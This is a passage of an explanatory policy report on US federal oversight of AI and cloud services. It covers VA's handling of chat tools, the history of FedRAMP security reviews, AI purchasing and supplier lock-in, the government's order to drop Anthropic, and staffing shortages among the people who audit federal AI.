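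The audit team itself used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. It checked the output against the sources and concluded that this use was not high-impact. That conclusion is sensible, and it shows why no single label suits every use of a chat tool.

#### Nobody could trace an error

The first warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health care arm, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The chief AI officer and the National AI Institute, an office of three people, led AI efforts in health care through an informal partnership. They did not consult VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools. The center's AI lead described one meeting and several attempts to make contact, none of which led to a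 joint group.

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system shared with the Defense Department, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The system had no category for AI. In 2025 the patient safety center asked to add AI to the list of causes but received no formal decision. The auditors searched the reports for any mention of AI and found none.

That result is weak evidence of safety, because nothing in a patient's record marks a note as AI-written. A reviewer who finds a wrong dose in such a note has no reason to suspect the chat tool and will probably file the report under the outcome for the patient. The result is not evidence of harm either. VA OIG did not identify a patient whom the tools had hurt, test the tools, or compare AI-written notes with notes clinicians write unaided, which also contain mistakes. The report establishes that VA had no means of finding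 out whether a slower rollout would have served patients better, but it can't settle that question because VA OIG didn't estimate how much time the tools save.

#### Recommendations and progress

The inspector general made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
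2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should be adapted for chat tools in clinical work.
3. Build AI into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report problems.

The second recommendation asks VA to consider the safeguards but does not ask it to apply the high-impact label. VA agreed with the second and third recommendations, and agreed "in principle" with the first. Its plan goes further than the second requires. The department says it will write guidance for clinical use of general-purpose AI that requires performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, and sets penalties for misuse. If it does, chat tools will get most of the safeguards that the high-impact label would have brought.

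Within months of the January warning, VA put a patient safety representative on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the safety center supplied material for the launch of new AI products. The center also plans to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system and to run a campaign encouraging staff to report AI-related events. In June VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open. VA aims to complete them by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI.

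## Did security review keep up with the move to the cloud?

OMB's seven practices don't apply to a chat tool without the high-impact label, but an agency that uses the tool as a cloud service must still put it through the security review for such services. Auditors have examined that review repeatedly since it began in 2011. Agencies were using many cloud services years before those services passed the review, and that gap closed slowly.

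### How an agency authorizes a cloud service

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently. OMB designed the program so that they could do the work once and share it. The path that many agencies have used has five steps:

1. The provider writes a security plan. The plan explains how the service meets each required control, which is a specific safeguard such as encrypting data in transit, and which controls the agency must handle itself. The controls come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and services that hold more sensitive data must meet more of them.
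2. A third-party assessor, which the provider hires and pays, tests the controls and reports the results. The provider adds a plan for fixing the weaknesses.
3. An agency that wants the service reviews this package. If an official accepts the remaining risk, he or she signs a security authorization and the agency can start using the service.
4. FedRAMP's office reviews the package too. If it approves, it lists the service as authorized in an online marketplace, and other agencies can rely on the same package. Each of them still signs its own authorization.
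5. The provider regularly sends its customers security reports, such as the results of vulnerability scans. Each agency is supposed to read them and to monitor its own share of the controls, for example by reviewing logs of activity in the system.

For years there was also a Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of Defense, Homeland Security and GSA. It set the minimum requirements, according to *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) by ITIF, a technology think tank.

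Because an agency approves a service before FedRAMP's office finishes its review, thousands of employees may be using the service while reviewers are still asking questions about it. One agency's mistake can also spread to others that rely on the same security package. In a 2022 law, Congress told agencies to lean toward accepting products that FedRAMP has already authorized, though they may still ask for more. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) quotes Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as saying "We need to trust one another" about agencies' reluctance to accept these authorizations.

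### Use came before review

Cloud First gave agencies a first deadline of December 2011 to have at least one service running in the cloud. OMB announced the requirement for FedRAMP security reviews that same month, on December 8.

The first audit of the policy, GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2012), covered seven agencies. All seven met the December deadline, but 19 of their 20 plans lacked something OMB required. Seven plans had no cost estimate. None of the plans for moving an existing function to the cloud covered retiring the old system, which would still cost money and need protection if left running. Officials said they mostly lacked the information when they wrote the plans. The Small Business Administration later canceled the two services that had no cost estimates or goals, which satisfied GAO.

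Two years later, inspectors general at 19 civilian agencies jointly reviewed 77 commercial cloud contracts, out of 348 that Data Center Knowledge valued at about $12 billion. Agencies had until June 5, 2014, two and a half years after the announcement, to bring their cloud systems into line with FedRAMP. FEDweek reported that 59 of the systems had missed the deadline and that nine of the 19 agencies had no accurate inventory of their cloud systems. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinated the review, later raised the number of systems that missed the deadline to 60, or 78%. According to the addendum to CIGIE's *Cloud Computing Initiative Report*, an inspector general had wrongly judged a National Labor Relations Board system compliant.

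A system that missed the deadline may still have been secure, since the agency might have checked it some other way. But Federal News Network (2015) reported that all 77 contracts also lacked detailed terms that federal guidance recommended. An OMB official promised to keep improving oversight.

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that OMB still was not monitoring compliance effectively five years later. GAO surveyed 24 agencies and 47 cloud providers. FedRAMP authorizations at the agencies had risen from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, but 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use the program. One agency was using 90 services without FedRAMP authorization, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. If both sets of figures count each service once for every agency using it, about a fifth of the cloud services in use had bypassed the program. The true share was probably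 higher, because agencies can report only the services they know about. However, nearly half of the agencies said FedRAMP had improved the security of their data.

GAO also examined the authorization files of four agencies and found gaps at all of them, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. GSA had no rule requiring its staff to send authorization letters to the FedRAMP office. The office uses these letters to identify whom to warn when a provider loses its authorization or has a security incident.

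GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that by April 2023 authorizations had grown by about another 60%, to nearly 1,500, and the number of agencies that reported using unauthorized services had fallen from 15 to nine. In July 2024 OMB told agencies to give FedRAMP copies of their authorization letters. It also began asking agencies which cloud services they used and whether their letters were on file. These steps gave the requirement its first monitoring system, more than twelve years after OMB announced it.

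### After the signature

Agencies made less visible progress on monitoring services after authorizing them. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2023) checked 15 cloud systems at the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury against six security practices and found that no department had fully carried out all six on all its systems. The departments had monitoring plans but did not always follow them. Nextgov's *Four federal departments have not fully implemented cloud security practices, GAO says* (2023) reports that each department also had at least one system whose provider it had not required to comply with FedRAMP.

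Homeland Security replied that it already reviewed one provider's reports through its seat on the Joint Authorization Board. GAO wanted evidence that the officials responsible for that system had read them, and the department supplied the evidence in July 2024. By April 2026 the four departments had fully carried out 26 of GAO's 35 recommendations, a much better record than agencies had on its 2023 AI recommendations.

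An agency has little leverage over a provider if their contract does not say what the provider must deliver. Cloud Smart, OMB's 2019 policy, therefore requires a service level agreement, which sets the expected performance, how to measure it and what happens if the provider falls short. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) reports that all 24 large agencies had guidance making the chief information officer responsible for overseeing modernization, but only six had guidance that fully covered service level agreements. Ten had partial guidance and eight had none. Six agencies told GAO that they used agreements written by the provider. GAO was judging guidance, so an agency without any may still have negotiated good contracts.

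GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the newest audit, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: State, Transportation, VA and the Small Business Administration. It checked monitoring, plans for responding to security incidents, and service level agreements.

- Transportation had done everything for both systems.
- State had done everything for one. It could not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for the other.
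- VA could not show that it had collected or reviewed activity logs for either system, although its own directive requires it to collect them.
- The Small Business Administration could not show that it had used any tool to look for vulnerabilities in either system.

Agencies had fully monitored three of the eight systems. GAO excluded agencies it had recently audited, then chose four at random from groups with more and fewer authorizations, so the result lacks the bias of audits that start from a complaint. Eight systems are still too few to estimate a government-wide rate. The ratings depend on documents, so some of the gaps may be only in the records. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, and it is unknown whether any is a chat tool.

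Poor inventories of cloud systems make the security problem worse. CIGIE's *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026) draws on 35 audits published between 2014 and 2024. The Interior Department's inspector general found the department's list of cloud systems inaccurate in 2015 and incomplete in 2024. At Interior, a system that is not on the list does not go through security authorization. If an office signs up for an AI service without headquarters knowing, that service will not go through authorization either.

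### Five years on one product

The audits count missing authorizations and monitoring failures but contain little about the quality of the reviews. ProPublica examined the review of GCC High, Microsoft's version of its Office services for sensitive government data. It drew on internal memos, emails, logs and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

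The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the system encrypted it. Microsoft said that producing these for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where the system encrypted and decrypted data. The reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

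According to a former reviewer, the two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the full picture either. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with that decision and says it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the product. That is about twelve weeks' work for one person over three and a half years, so waiting must have accounted for much of the delay. A few months earlier, Chinese hackers had stolen officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had authorized. Conrad came away from a call with the White House believing it would back him if he held firm.

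The Justice Department backed Microsoft. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that the department and the assessor had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP should accept their findings. Melinda Rogers, the Justice official who had approved the product, supported him. Removing a system that a whole department uses is expensive, and without FedRAMP's authorization she would have had to answer for any serious hack. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the job had no connection with her decisions.

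In 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team. The team reviewed two of the many services in GCC High and found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, 2024, partly because a refusal would affect several agencies already using it. The authorization came with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks.

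Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, that it never received the 2024 team's criticism and that it has met FedRAMP's conditions. Bergin blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. His complaint has some support, since GAO found in a 2019 audit that FedRAMP's guidance on its requirements was not always clear. Bergin also pointed out, fairly, that FedRAMP approves the assessors and then rejected one assessor's conclusion. But when ProPublica read him the 2024 findings, he called them "pretty damning".

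GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP has made significant reforms since 2020. It also said that assessors should report any problems in a formal finding so that the provider can fix them.

ProPublica does not trace any breach to the missing diagrams, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centers. In 2025, however, department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service systems including GCC High, although department rules barred non-US citizens from such work. Microsoft's written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers. The company says it told Justice officials about the practice before 2020, and it has since ended it.

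One case cannot show how often FedRAMP yields to pressure, and few products are as hard to refuse as Microsoft's. But the same incentive applies to other products. The longer agencies use a product during its review, the harder it is to reject, and the most popular products are the hardest. A chat tool with hundreds of thousands of federal users would be similarly hard to reject.

### FedRAMP in late 2026

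FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and has boasted of record numbers of authorizations. GSA told ProPublica that agencies, not FedRAMP, decide whether a service is secure enough. But in a 2024 memo, OMB asked for a program with the expertise to check providers' security claims itself, and in June 2026 GAO still cited that memo as the policy agencies must follow. An agency that relies on FedRAMP's approval, as the 2022 law encourages, may think that FedRAMP has checked the provider's claims as OMB asked, when FedRAMP has left the agency to decide whether the service is secure enough.

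In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a process intended to cut authorization times by up to half. The old process relies heavily on written descriptions of security. Under 20x, providers supply measurements called Key Security Indicators, automating as much as they can so that agencies can see current data. For example, instead of promising in writing to fix serious flaws quickly, a provider could submit data on how quickly it has been fixing them.

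The new process also lets providers apply without an agency sponsor, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). This removes an obstacle, since providers had told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. It also means that FedRAMP may review a product that no agency has examined.

FedRAMP published the final rules in June 2026, and the old path closes on June 11, 2027. The rules replace the old low, moderate and high levels with Classes A through D. Class A is a new entry level. Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, describes Class B as for light or small-scale use and Class C as for services that a whole agency may use. Class D, for the most sensitive data, has not opened yet.

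AI products got priority. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) said that it would move conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers to the front of the queue if they met five conditions:

1. The service has standard business features, such as single sign-on and control over what each user can access.
2. The provider keeps an agency's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves without the agency's permission.
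3. At least five of the 24 largest agencies want it, or the Chief Information Officers Council recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
5. The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of the conditions concerns how the model behaves, such as whether instructions hidden in a document can trick it into disclosing data.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to get the lowest level of authorization by early November 2025, but at the end of December GSA was still expecting its first three AI authorizations, in January. The two-month target was evidently optimistic. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position in early November 2026:

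| Provider | Product | Status under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, the first full certification in that class |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Class C, from the pilot |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Class B, from the pilot |
| Anthropic | At least one product | In process |

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the company's models into their own software, had reached the moderate level. Its engineers had put the indicators in place, collected evidence and gone through rounds of validation and review. Agencies can read the results in an online portal that OpenAI runs. The company stresses that each agency still makes its own authorization decision. It plans to keep adding features under a process that notifies customers of significant changes. That process suits products that change every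 few months, which the Brookings researchers said the older reviews handled badly, but it also requires someone at each agency to read the notices.

Use was again ahead of review. By the time of OpenAI's announcement, most of the largest agencies had given thousands of employees a major chatbot. Some of these tools may have been running under older authorizations, so the agencies did not necessarily break the rules. FedRAMP said in November that agencies were widely using products from the 20x pilot, but that it "lacks the necessary data at this time" to show this use in its marketplace.

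In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that VA also lets vendors win cloud contracts before they are certified. This opens the competition to newer companies, but it may also commit VA to a supplier before the review is over, which is how the pressure to approve GCC High began.

### Better evidence or a formality?

FedRAMP argues for 20x on the grounds that measurements are better evidence than descriptions, and the audits mostly support this. A security plan records what a provider intends to do, and the agencies that GAO audited in 2023 and 2026 often had sensible plans but no proof that they had followed them. Frequent, standardized data would let an agency's software flag a problem that an overworked analyst might miss in a monthly report. A GSA pilot led GAO to close one of its 2019 recommendations, on automating the monitoring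 of cloud services. But a pilot shows only that the data can be sent, and GAO's 2026 findings suggest that some agencies were not reading the reports they already had.

Measurements cover only what someone has decided to measure. If a provider reports that it encrypts all 400 connections on its list, that is reassuring only if the list is complete. With GCC High, reviewers could not see where the data went, and an indicator built on Microsoft's own list of connections would have had the same gap. Finding a missing connection takes an expert with time to look. FedRAMP had nearly 100 products in the 20x pipeline in November and eventually wants thousands. Two thousand would be more than 80 for each current employee.

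The pace of FedRAMP certification does not fit very well with former staff's description of the program as a rubber stamp. The first Class A certification came more than 17 months after GSA announced 20x, and by early November only one product had earned a full Class C certification. But FedRAMP had admitted about 26 products at Classes B and C through the pilot before the rules were final.

The pace and number of certifications don't show how carefully FedRAMP reviewed products. A better test would be whether it rejects a popular product, or suspends one when its measurements worsen. The 20x process gives FedRAMP a better basis for doing so than the old paperwork did, because a worsening measurement is harder to dispute than a missing diagram. FedRAMP would still have to act against a product that agencies were already using, and in December 2024 it decided not to.

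## What did the government learn about cost and dependence on suppliers?

FedRAMP authorized GCC High partly because agencies were already using it. An agency can act on a security warning or other evidence of a fault only if it can stop using the product, which depends on its budget and contract. An agency that does not know what a language model costs cannot tell whether it could afford another. Without a contractual right to test the model, it may never find a fault. If its records and staff routines fit only one supplier, it will probably keep using a faulty model while it looks for a replacement.

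### Cloud savings that nobody added up

In 2019 GAO asked 16 agencies what they had saved by moving to the cloud. Thirteen reported savings totaling $291 million, about a third of one percent of what the government then spent on technology in a single year. The true figure was probably higher, because agencies had no consistent way to track savings. OMB did not require them to report any, so they had to collect the numbers specially for GAO. Officials at 15 of the 16 agencies described significant benefits, such as better customer service, but without consistent records of savings, nobody could say whether the move had paid for itself.

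GAO recommended that OMB require agencies to report cloud savings every quarter. In March 2024 an OMB official said OMB did not intend to, and the recommendation was still open in November 2025. The Defense Department also declined to set up its own tracking of savings. At least seven other departments set up tracking, but GAO recorded the results only between March 2022 and January 2024, three to almost five years after the audit. Agencies reported billions in savings on data centers, where Congress required yearly reviews.

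GAO also wanted agencies to finish assessing which of their systems could move to the cloud. Starting in fiscal 2023, OMB no longer asked for those assessments, and GAO then closed the recommendation for at least five departments that had not finished.

### Cloud buying in 2026

In June 2026 GAO published a review of how 24 agencies buy cloud services. Senior officials most often described these problems:

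| Problem | Agencies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Controlling costs required changes in how they manage technology | 17 |
| OMB and the standards institute had issued conflicting guidance on software | 17 |
| Purchasing regulations were out of date | 15 |
| Authorized cloud services were hard to obtain | 15 |
| Using several suppliers raised new technical issues, such as making their systems work together | 11 |
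| Limited resources made it hard to recruit cloud staff | 10 |

Officials described these difficulties to GAO, which did not measure what each one cost. GAO also could not give a total for cloud spending because the government's purchasing data were not precise enough. OMB told GAO that it uses the same data to decide on cloud purchases, and officials at 22 of the 24 agencies said they relied mainly on past purchasing data.

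Cloud costs are hard to manage partly because providers generally bill for actual use, so an agency learns what it has spent after staff have spent it. GAO recommended that GSA address how agencies manage these costs. GSA disagreed, and GAO stands by the recommendation. Some AI services bill the same way, and an agent that takes many steps to finish a task can run up charges without anyone typing another request.

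### How a free upgrade became a subscription

The best-documented case of dependence is Microsoft's free security upgrade, which agencies ended up paying for because switching was too costly. A former salesperson said this was the plan, while Microsoft says it was only meeting an urgent request from the administration.

Both accounts can be true, because a supplier can benefit from dependence without planning it. If a rival charges $20 a month per user, and the cost of switching adds $15 a month per user when spread over the contract, the current supplier can charge almost $35 and still cost the agency less. Switching security products also means some weeks of weaker protection, which few officials would want to approve.

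### AI for a dollar

In August 2025 GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under its OneGov program, which negotiates prices for the whole government. Agencies could get the companies' chat tools for a dollar or less. In early 2026 FedScoop described Anthropic's offer as $1 a year for each agency, but later coverage described it as $1 per user.

Anthropic's offer was due to end in September 2026, but that month the company extended it to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). That left Google's Gemini as the only OneGov deal due to expire at the end of September, according to Robles (2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). The extension gave agencies more time to decide whether Claude is worth a higher price.

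A month is not much time to prepare for that decision. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, so an agency may need more time to buy a replacement than even the original discount lasted. Budgets don't help either, because agencies started planning for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, around the spring of 2025, before the offers existed.

Unlike Microsoft's upgrade, the AI offers came from several competitors at about the same time, so an agency could try more than one before choosing. GSA's own platform, USAi, gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA chose to pay by usage instead of buying a license for every employee because it did not expect most employees to use the platform much.

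### Thirteen AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found four agencies failing to collect lessons from their purchases. It covers 13 purchases and 44 contracts and agreements, the earliest from 2018. GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, and all five agencies reported trouble in the same six areas. The table lists each area with one example and the advice from M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI.

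| Area | Example | What OMB tells agencies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to experts | VA staff buying a tool for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor | Form teams from purchasing, technology, security, privacy and legal offices |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage model's results with state and federal partners | Settle in the contract who owns and may use what |
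| Slow purchasing | VA's two-year contracts | Use contracts based on results; GSA is to plan guides on ways to buy |
| Requirements and contract terms | Early contracts for Maven, which analyzes military imagery, had no clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries | State clear requirements and desired outcomes |
| Testing | FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract and could not make the vendor test it after the award | Test before buying and regularly afterwards, with data the vendor has not seen |
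| Price and total cost | The Army's combat vehicle | Ask vendors for transparent prices and count running costs |

The Army wanted AI to help a new infantry combat vehicle find targets. It received proposals priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have added more than $500 million a year in license fees to the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for cheaper terms. It could refuse because it had not yet built its vehicles around the product. Refusing the same price at a renewal would have been much harder, with the software already installed and crews trained on it.

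Suppliers sometimes add AI that agencies did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, though GSA had not defined a requirement for one. GAO notes that agencies get new features faster this way, but they run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of a model becoming less reliable if the contract has no terms on AI.

Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would have liked to see contract terms that others had already tried. The policies of the four agencies that made the purchases did not make anyone responsible for recording such terms. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

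The sample also contains some evidence that agencies can stop using an AI tool. Of the 13 tools, agencies had retired three by February 2026: VA's suicide prevention tool, which never went into full use, and FEMA's damage and planning tools. Each did one specialized job, and a chat tool that tens of thousands of employees open every day would be harder to withdraw.

### The new purchasing rules

OMB wrote M-25-22 partly to prevent lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays. Under the memo, agencies should encourage proposals that let them move their data and models to another supplier, and contracts should address lock-in directly. An agency that decides not to renew a contract should work with the vendor to carry out its terms on rights and data. OMB gave agencies until December 29, 2025 to update their policies to comply. GAO considers the memo a good starting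 point that depends on agencies following through. The cloud precedent is not encouraging, since most agencies still lacked full guidance on service level agreements years after OMB began requiring them.

GSA's contract clause of October 2026 is firmer, because it binds the supplier. It took effect on October 19 for purchases in which a language model handles government data, including chatbots, agents and office software with AI built in. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe its main terms:

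- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. A June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.
- The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors.
- The supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety limits, worsens its performance or increases bias.
- The supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
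- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including the kind a user accepts with a click.
- If the government ends an order because the supplier failed, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system stops at 25% of the order.

The last term works poorly with the discounted offers. On a $1 order, the cap would be 25 cents, and the agency would pay nearly the whole cost of removal.

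GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it applies before the formal rulemaking, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add it in November to its main schedule contracts, which it says accounted for more than $52.5 billion in sales of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Suppliers and lawyers who had criticized the drafts were partly relieved, but Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that they still worried about how the clause would work. A right to suspend a model helps an agency only if the agency can do its work without that model.

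### The order to drop Anthropic

In 2026 the government unintentionally tested that ability. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the software be available for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down, President Trump told all agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security.

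| Agency | What it did | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Removed Anthropic from USAi and its schedule contracts | Same day |
| Health and Human Services | Shut off Claude across the department and said it would keep users' history | Within days |
| State | Put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behind its chatbot, StateChat | Within four days |
| Defense | Moved about 90% of classified work to other models | Six and a half months |

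Turning off a chat tool took days, but the State Department replaced Claude with an older model. Reuters reported in *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) that the department told staff it would use GPT-4.1 "for now". According to Nextgov/FCW (2026), GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Nextgov/FCW also reported that employees who had built their own tools on Claude were asked to move off it by March 6, a week after the order. Unless State had tested GPT-4.1 on its own work before the order, it had almost no time to do so. FedScoop found that Health and Human Services was still waiting for guidance after it had shut Claude off.

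The Pentagon had made Claude part of the systems it uses to sort and analyze intelligence. In mid-March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the products then in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). It takes this long, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to remove each connection separately and a replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Each model also makes its own characteristic mistakes, so people who have learned to catch Claude's have to learn to catch its replacement's, even if the contract has a portability clause.

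The department aimed to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting. It had stopped by early October, a little over seven months after the order. For most of that time the military relied on a supplier that its own leaders had declared a security risk, presumably because they judged that losing the tool would be worse. They would have faced the same choice between a bad tool and none if they had been leaving because of a dangerous fault in the model.

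Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in July 2025. Yet these agreements had not given it a ready alternative inside its classified systems, where it needed one.

The disruption from replacing Anthropic's models is hard to judge because the people describing it have an interest in how it is seen. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the replacement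 had no operational impact. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as access to email, so the remark is weak evidence about the models. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). There seems to be no public figure for the total cost of the change.

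Courts have since blocked the cutoff for civilian agencies but let the military's exclusion stand. A federal judge in California paused the government-wide order on March 26, and GSA put Anthropic's models back. In late August the judge ruled the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the judge barred the government from enforcing the cutoff. The Pentagon had also used a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington hears challenges under it. In September that court upheld the exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That autumn, civilian agencies could buy Claude at a discount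 while the military was finishing its removal.

The Pentagon now plans to use several companies' models at once, which should make any one company easier to drop. That also means more models for the department to test, authorize and monitor. In GAO's June review, ten of the 24 agencies said they were already struggling to recruit the cloud staff they needed.

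## Can the overseers do their work?

As the Pentagon adds AI suppliers, more models need checking. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Other offices that check federal AI have also lost people since January 2025. GAO still has about 3,000 employees, but several agencies have refused to give it information, and its next leader may come from OMB.

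### Inside the agencies

OMB's seven practices do not apply to AI inside national security systems, so much military AI depends on the Defense Department's own Responsible AI program. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a plan in 2022 with 64 tasks for putting them into practice. GAO reported in October 2026 that the chief digital and AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies (which the department calls components) carry it out.

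A division of that office runs the program. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. Chief AI officers in civilian agencies have much the same two duties. A 2023 memo authorized the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report at length. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganizes. The whole office also lost standing in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

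The department reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division. That ratio overstates the staff shortage because components have their own responsible AI staff, although officials said the true number of uses was probably higher. Unfinished work is a better measure. In April 2026, almost four years after the department published its plan, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete.

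A council that lets components share information on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had problems during that period that collaboration might have eased. The council now meets again but has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

GAO also surveyed ten components, asking each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

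| Question about the selected use | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had taken this step |
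| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven had taken this step |

Components were better at creating oversight bodies than at saying what those bodies would check. A "did not know" answer may mean that another office handles monitoring or that nobody does. One Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers disclosed too little about their models.

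GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the department. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about an eighth to three quarters. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth told the department in his strategy to move faster. The department agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing, but GAO gives no date for either.

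Civilian agencies have shortages too. VA's National AI Institute has three people and FedRAMP has about two dozen. GAO found from OPM's own figures that OPM's chief information officer's office lost 167 full-time positions, or 49%, between fiscal 2024 and 2026. OPM's Merit System Accountability & Compliance office, which reviews how agencies hire and manage staff, shrank by 41%. In the same period, OPM told agencies that AI may screen résumés without the high-impact label if officials actually read the applications, but OPM now has fewer people to check whether they do.

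### Do agencies act on audits?

GAO's recommendations give the longest record of how agencies respond to oversight. The table puts the AI audits beside the older ones.

| Subject of GAO's recommendations | Carried out | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, from the previous two years | 7 of 81 (9%) | March 2018 |
| Data centers | About 72 of 125 (58%) | 2021 |
| Data centers | 110 of 126 (87%) | December 2022 |
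| Security of cloud systems at four departments, 2023 | 26 of 35 (74%) | April 2026 |
| AI across the government, December 2023 | 4 of 35 (11%) | July 2025 |
| Homeland Security's AI for cybersecurity, February 2024 | 8 of 8 | Within a year |
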